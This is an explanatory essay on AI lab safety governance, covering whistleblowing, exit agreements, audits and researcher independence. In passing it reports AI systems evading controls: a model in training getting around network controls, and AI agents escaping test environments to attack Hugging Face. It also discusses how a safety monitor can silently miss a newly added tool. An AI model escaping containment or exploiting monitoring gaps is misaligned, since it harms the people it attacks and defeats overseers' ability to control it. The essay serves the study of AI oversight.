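# Whistleblowing, independent audits and researcher independence at AI labs

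## How an AI lab can miss harms its own staff could see

Whistleblowing, independent audits and researcher independence are three ways to alert people who can act on a danger inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company. The companies that build the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves whether those systems are safe enough to train and release, and they stand to gain by going ahead. When they judge wrongly, the first evidence may be in test results, monitoring logs and internal messages that only their staff can read.

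An AI lab, or frontier developer, is a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts these models among the "foundation models", which take large amounts of data and computing power to make and serve as the base for many applications. A lab has to make several safety decisions about each model: whether to start or continue training it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it.

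Risk begins well before release. In its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.) The risk rises again if staff then use the model inside the company and connect it to the internet, the company's code and its message channels, according to the summary of OpenAI's policy in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

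### Who decides, and on whose advice

A lab sets out how it will make these decisions in a safety framework. This policy lists the dangers the lab tests for, the level of capability at which it will add protections, and sometimes the point at which it would stop. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a detailed example, although the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

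The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability. Before a release, staff run evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and the remaining risk. A model at the Critical level needs protections even during development.

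Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate, but it cannot block anything. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the panel and makes every final decision, with or without the panel's participation. The board can reverse those decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them. CIO Dive reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on that committee when the board created it. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* later made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and named no OpenAI executive among its members. Company leaders still brief the committee on the safety evaluations, so its view of a model starts with what they tell it.

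An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust may also request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

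The safety team, which runs the evaluations and builds the protections, ranks below the decision-makers, and management can reorganise it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). People outside the company had little way to tell who was right.

These frameworks may bind companies only loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal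 audit. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a lab may do more or less than its framework promises. AI risk management is also newer than risk management in the industries the criteria came from, but that explains only part of the low scores, since a company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would have scored 54%.

A lab's internal safety processes do sometimes stop training or releases. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger protections. IT之家 reported that later that month OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a model in training got around its network controls. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic paused general releases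 in November. Each company chose to accept these interruptions, but a company can also loosen its own rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi relays the complaint that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop unilaterally.

### Missing information and the pull to go ahead

Harms get past these safeguards for two main reasons. The first is that outsiders who might object lack the facts. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a relationship knows much more than the other. Bommasani and colleagues write of "systemic opacity" in the industry, including gaps in what companies disclose about safety practices and pre-release testing. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting legislation, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the asymmetry is especially large in AI because the technology changes fast and few people outside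 the companies understand it or the culture around it. Daniela Amodei of Anthropic (2026) conceded the general point when she introduced a report on her company's progress, writing that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

Information can also fail to spread within a company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped their test environment in the weeks before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. No court has tested the claim. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta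 Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

The other reason is that the people who do have the facts gain when the company goes ahead. Much of their pay is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which are worth more if the company grows. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year therefore depends on the company's value. These employees lose something right away if the company delays. A disaster would also lower the value of their shares, but it may never happen, and much of the damage would fall on people who own no shares.

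Deadlines and concern for their standing with colleagues both discourage staff from raising problems, because a delay holds up their colleagues' work. In August 2026, OpenAI held back training runs until they met stricter requirements. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that for as long as this took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Someone who raises a problem just before a launch knows that doing so takes up other people's time.

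Competition further discourages caution. OpenAI has said that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together.

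### Five conditions, and a fault found a week before release

A correction route is a way for information about a harm to reach someone who can act on it when the lab's normal decisions have missed or ignored it. It works only if someone sees the harm, understands what it means, can report it without facing consequences they can't bear, is believed, and reaches a person with the power to act. If any of these five conditions fails, the route fails. If each condition held four times out of five, independently of the others, information about roughly one harm in three would reach someone who could act (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

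In a hypothetical case, a lab is about to release a model, and its argument that the model is safe rests partly on software that watches the model and alerts staff to anything suspicious. (OpenAI's real system uses classifiers to pick out suspicious activity, passes it to automated investigators, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.) A week before the launch, an engineer who maintains the lab's data systems notices that for nine days the monitor has raised no alerts about a newly added tool, which lets the model run code on a customer's machine.

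She has seen something that nobody outside the company could have seen. The public summary will give only the monitor's success rate, from tests that predate the tool. She does not yet know what she has found. The monitor's silence could mean that the model behaves well, or that the tool's records never reach the monitor. She has to know how the logs flow to tell which, and she has to know that the release decision relies on the monitor to see why it matters. In a large company, different people may know these two things. After an evening with the logs, she is fairly sure that the records never arrive.

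Now she has to decide whether to risk saying so. Her manager has promised the launch date, and some of her shares have not vested. If she is in the United States on a work visa, losing her job could mean losing the right to stay. Ganz and Koch raise this danger for the many non-citizens in the industry. They also point out that a safety researcher in her place might have less protection in some states, because her employer could argue that reporting problems was just part of her job.

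She reports it anyway, and the product lead answers that a well-behaved model wouldn't set off any alerts. To be believed, she needs someone to make the model use the new tool for a harmless action that the monitor should flag, then wait for the alert. The test requires an afternoon and permission to use the system.

If the alert never comes, the finding still has to reach someone who can move the date, which her manager cannot do. At a company with OpenAI's 2025 arrangements, the advisory panel could recommend a delay, the chief executive could order one, and the board could impose one if it heard in time. She might also go to a government agency, but Ganz and Koch stress that an agency needs the technical expertise to evaluate such a report and the power to act on it. They think the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen. Weak oversight therefore also discourages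 people from reporting problems.

### Three routes around the normal decision

A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger under its control to someone who may be able to act. Whistleblowing's main strength is that insiders can see and understand the problem, since an engineer already has the logs and can read them. Its main weakness is that the burden falls on one person. Ganz and Koch cite figures from a 2018 law review article showing that, in other industries, whistleblowers surfaced 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures don't cover external auditors, and they concern fraud, where records can often settle whether someone broke a rule. They are decent evidence that insiders notice problems, but weak evidence of how well whistleblowing would work for a disputed judgement about an AI model.

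In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information checks a developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. Its strength is credibility, because the criteria are set before any dispute and the auditor can show how the evidence measures up to them. The auditor can also report directly to the board or a regulator. What the auditor can find depends on the access the lab gives. An auditor allowed to plant test actions in the new tool would find the engineer's gap, while one who only read the Safeguards Report would miss it. Talking to staff also helps, which is why there has been argument over the terms for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a lab for a period. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers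 worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Researcher independence means that a researcher's pay, job, access and right to publish do not depend on whether a finding pleases those it concerns. It helps most with reporting harms, because an independent researcher can publish an unwelcome result and keep her livelihood, and readers have less reason to suspect her of shading it. It helps less with seeing them. A university researcher would probably never learn of this gap before the launch, but she might have shown a year earlier that monitors of this kind tend to miss newly added tools, which would have told the lab where to look. Bommasani and colleagues recommend protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators, meaning assurances that nobody will sue them or cut them off for testing in good faith under set rules.

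Whistleblowing, independent audits and researcher independence don't give someone who finds a harm the power to stop a release. Executives, boards, regulators and courts keep that power, so how useful each route is depends on how well it connects that person to one of them.

### Mistaken reports and legitimate secrets

The engineer could be wrong. The tool's records might go to a second monitor that her team has never heard of, in which case a week's delay would cost the company a good deal and protect nobody. Staff see only parts of a system, and an alarming log can have an ordinary explanation. A good reporting route therefore needs someone competent, with no stake in the launch date, to check the claim quickly. In her case, the afternoon's test is most of that check. The lab should not punish honest mistakes, or people will keep doubtful observations to themselves, and an observation made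 a week before a release will usually be doubtful.

Labs also have good reason to keep some things secret. An attacker could learn which tool to use from a full public account of the monitoring gap. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions. A lab could cite the same grounds to redact a passage that is merely embarrassing, and someone who reads only the redacted version cannot tell the difference. Whoever receives a report therefore needs to see the sensitive details in full, keep them from people who could misuse them, and keep the sender's name from anyone who might retaliate.

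## What whistleblowing is and when it is justified

The engineer who found the monitoring gap could object by arguing with her manager, writing to the board, sending the logs to a newspaper, signing a letter with colleagues, or resigning and warning the public. People loosely call all of these whistleblowing. They differ in what she reveals and to whom, and an argument that justifies one may not justify another.

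### What counts as whistleblowing

In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as the disclosure, by present or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations "that may be able to effect action". This is perhaps the most frequently used definition, according to *The Sound of Silence*, by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada.

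By this definition, a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice herself, so she has to persuade someone who has it. Her job may still require her to report problems. Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who reported overcharging for aircraft parts and then, he said, had to accept a transfer he did not want. Safety researchers at AI labs are in a similar position.

The practice must also be illegitimate, meaning that it exceeds the authority that members and society recognise the organisation as having. An AI lab employee who dislikes a legitimate decision and suggests a better one, such as releasing models more slowly, is dissenting but not whistleblowing. An employee who reports that the lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run is a whistleblower. The distinction is hard to draw in an industry with few settled rules. For AI, it makes sense for the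 definition to cover serious dangers under a company's control as well as wrongdoing, because a danger like the engineer's monitoring gap may be unintended and break no law.

In 1985, scholars disagreed about whether reporting wrongdoing inside an organisation counts as whistleblowing. Some accepted only disclosures to outsiders, and others accepted any report that went beyond the immediate supervisor. Near and Miceli included internal reports, arguing that even a report to a manager can threaten an organisation because it shows that someone knows about the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. By their definition, an engineer who writes to the board about the gap is a whistleblower.

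Leaking means sharing information without permission, whether or not it exposes wrongdoing. An employee who gives a journalist the company's product plans is leaking, but he isn't blowing the whistle. The engineer blows the whistle when she reports the gap through an approved channel, and she would also be leaking if she sent the logs to a newspaper. The philosopher Candice Delmas, writing about government secrets, finds good reasons to condemn people who unlawfully seize and spread national security information, but she also notes that leaks have often exposed serious government wrongdoing.

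Near and Miceli borrow the terms "voice" (objecting) and "exit" (leaving) from the economist Albert Hirschman. Someone who resigns quietly only exits. If she also warns the public, she adds voice, and her warning is whistleblowing if it identifies a practice that her former employer controls. By the same test, a hundred employees who sign a letter saying their company broke a testing promise are whistleblowers, but they are campaigning if the letter asks for a new law.

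### De George's conditions

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that people often think whistleblowing needs justifying. An employee has usually promised to keep her company's secrets, and colleagues rely on her discretion. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineers, adds that unjustified whistleblowing may harm the organisation and whistleblowers often make huge personal sacrifices.

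The business ethicist Richard De George justified whistleblowing by the harm it prevents. He was writing about engineers and other employees of large corporations who know that a product is unsafe. In a passage reproduced in *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006), he held that such an employee may go public if the product will do serious and considerable harm, she has told her superiors without success, and she has then exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right and the company's policy is wrong, and if there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

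The requirement to exhaust internal channels causes trouble when time is short. The engineer has a week, and the board may not meet before the launch. Going through every channel also warns the people responsible, who may then hide evidence or move her off the project. De George offered his conditions as a rule of thumb, so he could allow exceptions for emergencies, but much would then depend on what counts as an emergency.

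Another weakness of De George's conditions for a duty is that an employee with strong but incomplete evidence of a lethal defect has no duty to go public, and she can avoid acquiring one by not looking any further. A duty that may end someone's career ought to have a high threshold, but De George's threshold would be more convincing if it came with a duty to investigate.

### Davis's complicity theory

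The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1996 that this kind of theory does not fit what whistleblowers do, and he described three paradoxes. The first is that the theory treats whistleblowing as a duty to help others when one can do so with reasonable sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. The second is that the harm is sometimes missing, since some well-known whistleblowers exposed deceit or abuse of power that threatened nobody with physical injury. The third is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm, and some speak only after it has happened. For example, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, testified publicly after the explosion.

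Davis proposed that the duty to blow the whistle comes from the employee's own part in the wrong. She must disclose what she knows if she learned it through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong. The duty applies only if she also believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. These conditions do not require that disclosure will succeed or that anyone will be physically hurt. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* describes this justification as focusing on the distribution of guilt and contrasts it with the harm-preventing view.

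Davis's theory explains why people who build a dangerous system have a stronger duty to speak than strangers do, but it also excuses some people who seem to have a duty. Suppose an engineer on an unrelated team discovers the monitoring gap. Her work contributes nothing to the release, so under the theory she has no duty to report the gap, although customers are in as much danger as if she had built the monitor. If only future work counts, an engineer who did build it might escape the duty by resigning before the launch. Critics can fairly object that this puts the employee's clean conscience ahead of the people at risk.

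Defenders of De George also reject the three paradoxes. They argue that Davis misunderstood the theory and misread the standard cases, including Challenger and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Even if they are right, Davis identified complicity as a reason to speak, which De George's conditions leave out. The two theories work better together, because danger to others gives everyone who knows of it some reason to act, and complicity gives the builders another.

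### Documented evidence of a future harm

De George had in mind a defective product, which an engineer might have crash-tested. Many of the harms that worry AI researchers have not happened and may never happen. The condition that the product "will" do serious harm therefore has to mean that the product creates a serious risk, or else nobody could meet the condition in advance.

Documents can show that a risk exists. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance that a particular release will lead to a disaster. A reasonable observer could accept that figure, expect no disaster, and still conclude that the company should not go ahead. If employees gave equally sound warnings about twenty such releases, and the companies ignored them all, about nineteen releases would pass without a disaster. Many people would then wrongly dismiss the warnings as mistaken.

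In practice, nobody can document the figure of 5%, but an employee can more easily document the present state of the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical lab whose internal tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if a user gets round its restrictions. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to circumvent, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee could produce the results and the public statement, and an impartial observer could see that they conflict without predicting an attack.

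The evidence for a broader forecast, such as that AI will escape human control within ten years, consists of trends and arguments that informed people interpret differently. An employee who makes such a forecast can't currently meet De George's standard of documentation. She may still be permitted to speak, since he requires documentation only for a duty to speak.

The condition that going public must prevent the harm is even harder to meet, because a competitor may release a similar model if one lab holds back. Potential whistleblowers care whether reporting will work. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% named effectiveness as one of the two most important factors in motivating them to report, compared with about 40% who named protection from retaliation. But few of those employees could have had the strong evidence that De George demands. So his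 conditions will often permit an AI employee to warn of a future harm but rarely oblige her to.

Davis's theory works better for forecasts in one respect, because exposing people to a grave risk without their consent may be wrong even if no disaster follows. However, the theory requires the employee to be right that the company is doing wrong. That depends on whether the risk is acceptable, which she and the company's leaders disagree about.

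### Do insiders see what others miss?

Both theories matter in practice only if employees know about harms that other people would miss. The best evidence on this comes from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) tried to identify who first exposed each large alleged fraud at a US company.

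The researchers began with 2,171 lawsuits that groups of shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped those that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, which were more likely to be frivolous. That and some further screening left 216 cases. They then read about 800 news articles per case and credited whoever set the exposure in motion. At the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, although the press called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower.

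In 152 of the cases, the fraud came out by some route other than the company's own governance. Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group, but outsiders together exposed most of them. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and the media and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, exposed 7%.

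Access to inside information made a group about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. That advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines. They concluded that the effort of gathering information deters outsiders mainly in smaller cases, since outsiders will make that effort when the stakes are high. The study may undercount the frauds that employees exposed, because some employees may have secretly tipped off the journalists who got the credit.

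Employees did not always report the frauds they saw. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that a difference remained after they accounted for regulation and flatter hierarchies. Many employees in other industries had probably seen frauds and kept quiet. They had reason to, since 82% of the employees who came forward under their own names said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure, or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

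A more recent survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers smaller frauds. It describes 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, with a median loss of $104,000. Tips first exposed 43% of the cases, internal audits 15% and external audits no more than 5%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of the cases (0.43 × 0.55). About a third of the tips came from customers, vendors and other outsiders. The 40% that Ganz and Koch attribute to whistleblowers is close to ACFE's share for tips of all kinds, so it may overstate how much insiders contribute.

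Fraud is also a poor guide to AI risk, because it breaks a known rule and usually leaves records that can prove it. Only 11% of the frauds in ACFE's survey involved no attempt at concealment, and the most common concealment method was to create false paper documents, which an investigator can compare with genuine ones. At an AI lab, every log may be accurate and widely shared, and staff may still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

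The studies also differ in who the victim is. ACFE studies fraud against the employer, which has good reason to welcome a tip. The companies in Dyck and colleagues' study are more like an AI lab, since they could gain from the misconduct the whistleblower exposed. Neither study can count undiscovered frauds, and neither measures how often employees' accusations were false. The results probably apply best to a lab that hides a test result or lies about a safeguard, because such concealment resembles fraud. They provide little evidence about whether employees are better than outsiders at forecasting what AI will do.

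### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, the company accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information, but it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

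That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its most important secrets, and that he had shared it with board members after a security incident. He said the company reprimanded him for this and later told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive.

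OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

The memo to the board was whistleblowing under Near and Miceli's definition, because he reported a danger under the company's control to people who could act on it. By his own account, he sent the other document to outside researchers to get their comments, not to expose a wrong, so that was not whistleblowing. It may have been a leak, depending on whether the contents were confidential. The two sides disagree about which of these acts led OpenAI to fire him, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. If OpenAI fired him for the memo, it retaliated against a whistleblower, but if it fired him only for the document, it punished a breach of confidentiality, perhaps harshly.

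### Two collective letters

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign the company's exit terms. According to Bullock and Arnold, the signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

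The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk-related concerns, or take away vested financial benefits because of such criticism.
- They would set up an anonymous process for raising these concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism and let present and former employees raise concerns publicly, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
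- They would not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle resembles De George's rule about internal channels, except that "risk-related" is a lower bar than serious and considerable harm. A company might reasonably worry that an employee could publish secrets over a minor risk. The signatories partly addressed that worry by asking for a confidential process first, and a company that built a good one would give its staff less reason to go public. The letter did little whistleblowing itself, because it exposed no particular dangerous practice, but it asked for conditions in which other people could blow the whistle.

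The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is further from whistleblowing. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They were asking for a change in public policy, which did not require accusing their employers of anything. The letter still showed the government how many people inside the industry wanted such tools, which it might not have known.

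### Jacob Coxon and alarm without new facts

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026. CBS News reported his claim that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Coxon also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

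One objection to calling Coxon a whistleblower is that he disclosed no new fact. AI researchers had publicly warned about human extinction for years. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a definition of whistleblowing that requires the release of "non-public information, as a moral protest". Coxon protested, but he gave regulators no test result to examine or broken promise to investigate. If resignations like his count as whistleblowing, the word covers any strong opinion an employee voices when leaving, and employers will find it easier to dismiss people who have evidence.

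His defenders can reply that what insiders believe is evidence. Outsiders may suspect that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to make their products seem powerful, but a researcher who gives up his job over those dangers is harder to suspect of marketing. Hubinger's agreement also made it less likely that Coxon was describing only his own fears. The warning also reached people who could act on it. The Korea Times reported that more US lawmakers responded than had responded to earlier warnings by AI lab staff, including some who rarely join debates about governing AI. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because lawmakers were also reacting to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments. In a letter to OpenAI that week, for example, Senator Josh Hawley asked about the attack on Hugging Face.

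The reply shows that public alarm can be useful and that an insider's alarm deserves more weight than a stranger's, but it doesn't make Coxon's resignation a clear case of whistleblowing. His charge of irresponsible racing loosely fits Near and Miceli's definition because the companies control the practice, but an official would have to ask him what he had seen before checking it. An official who read the engineer's report about the monitor would already know which tool to test and what result would prove the engineer wrong.

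## Contracts, equity and internal channels: what keeps staff silent

Until May 2024, an engineer who left OpenAI and then criticised it in public risked losing shares she had already earned. Former employees leaked the exit papers, which show in detail how an AI lab can keep people quiet.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

Staff at OpenAI often received most of their pay as equity, which vested (became theirs) in stages. People in the technology industry usually think of vested equity as being like salary already in the bank. But OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell them only when the company arranged a sale, known as a tender offer.

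When an employee resigned from OpenAI, her equity terms required her to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days or lose her vested equity, according to a separation letter and release from the company (2024). In return for signing, she kept only what she had already earned. She gave up the right to sue over almost anything that had happened at the company, including retaliation.

She also accepted a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise a company. It barred her from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It also covered criticism of the company's officers, directors and investors. The clause had no end date and no exception for statements that were true or already public.

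Another clause required her to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and she was liable if one of them talked. Vox's first report, as quoted by the blogger Willison, said that even acknowledging the agreement was a breach. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no complaints or because she had signed. Departing employees also had trouble finding out what others had done.

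If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Disputes went to private arbitration, so the public was unlikely to hear of them.

OpenAI gave people little time to decide whether to sign. A second Vox article, reposted by North County Cruisers, described two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed, but another employee hired a lawyer and refused. OpenAI then told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, which would have left him with shares he could not sell.

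A court might have refused to enforce these terms against a genuine whistleblower. But Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even when the lawsuit would fail. A former employee would have had to risk most of her savings on winning in court.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. According to a *New York Times* report reprinted by the NZ Herald, he told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. In April 2024 he resigned and refused to sign the exit papers. He was prepared to lose all of his vested equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth.

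His refusal preserved his right to criticise the company, but he still could not reveal everything he knew, because the confidentiality agreement that OpenAI's staff signed when they joined remained in force.

Vox revealed the exit terms on 17 May. Altman apologised the next day and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual.

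Kokotajlo therefore did not forfeit anything in the end. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody else did either, so the clause kept people silent for years without the company ever enforcing it.

Altman's claim of ignorance is disputed. Jason Kwon, another executive, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the apology. But in April 2023 Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which included the rule that departing employees would lose vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. His signature doesn't prove that he read the rule. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and he filed the declaration in support of Elon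 Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The clauses had also applied to people who assessed AI labs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* is an online list of former employees who might still be bound. It originally included Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The list dropped her after she reported that OpenAI had recently released her. Some others on the list replied that they had never signed. Until an author made such a statement, readers of an outside assessment could not know whether that author was free to criticise OpenAI.

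OpenAI's promise left the law as it was, as Bullock and Arnold note, so another lab could still have offered its staff similar terms.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally stopped staff from speaking to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible violations to the agency. The complaint alleged that OpenAI had made employees give up the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). It also argued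 that OpenAI had misled its investors by breaking public promises about safety.

The 2024 release only partly supports the complaint. One paragraph let a former employee file charges with any state or federal agency and give it information, which helps OpenAI's case. But the same paragraph made her give up any money she might receive if an agency pursued a claim on her behalf. A later paragraph forbade her to disclose "proprietary information", including the company's policies and operating procedures, without written consent from the chief operating officer. A lawyer might conclude that the permission overrode this ban, but someone with seven days to sign and no lawyer might reasonably think she could not tell the SEC about a skipped safety test.

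That August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, according to Wilson and colleagues. Its argument about investors would in any case have limited value for AI safety, because a company that had made no promises about safety could not have broken them.

### Equity without a gagging clause

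Equity can keep staff quiet even if they have not signed an agreement to stay silent. Someone whose shares are about to vest has a reason to delay raising a concern until afterwards. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew much attention in September 2026, left after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial stake in the industry.

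Staff who keep shares after leaving a lab still depend on it financially, which makes them less likely to speak, though some do anyway. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not legally sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had ended. "So I'm just stuck," he said. The shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth, yet he had just told his former colleagues in public that AI labs were overvalued, which could only lower the value of his shares.

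### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an employee with $2 million in equity is deciding whether to report a danger. The figures below are invented to show how the risks combine.

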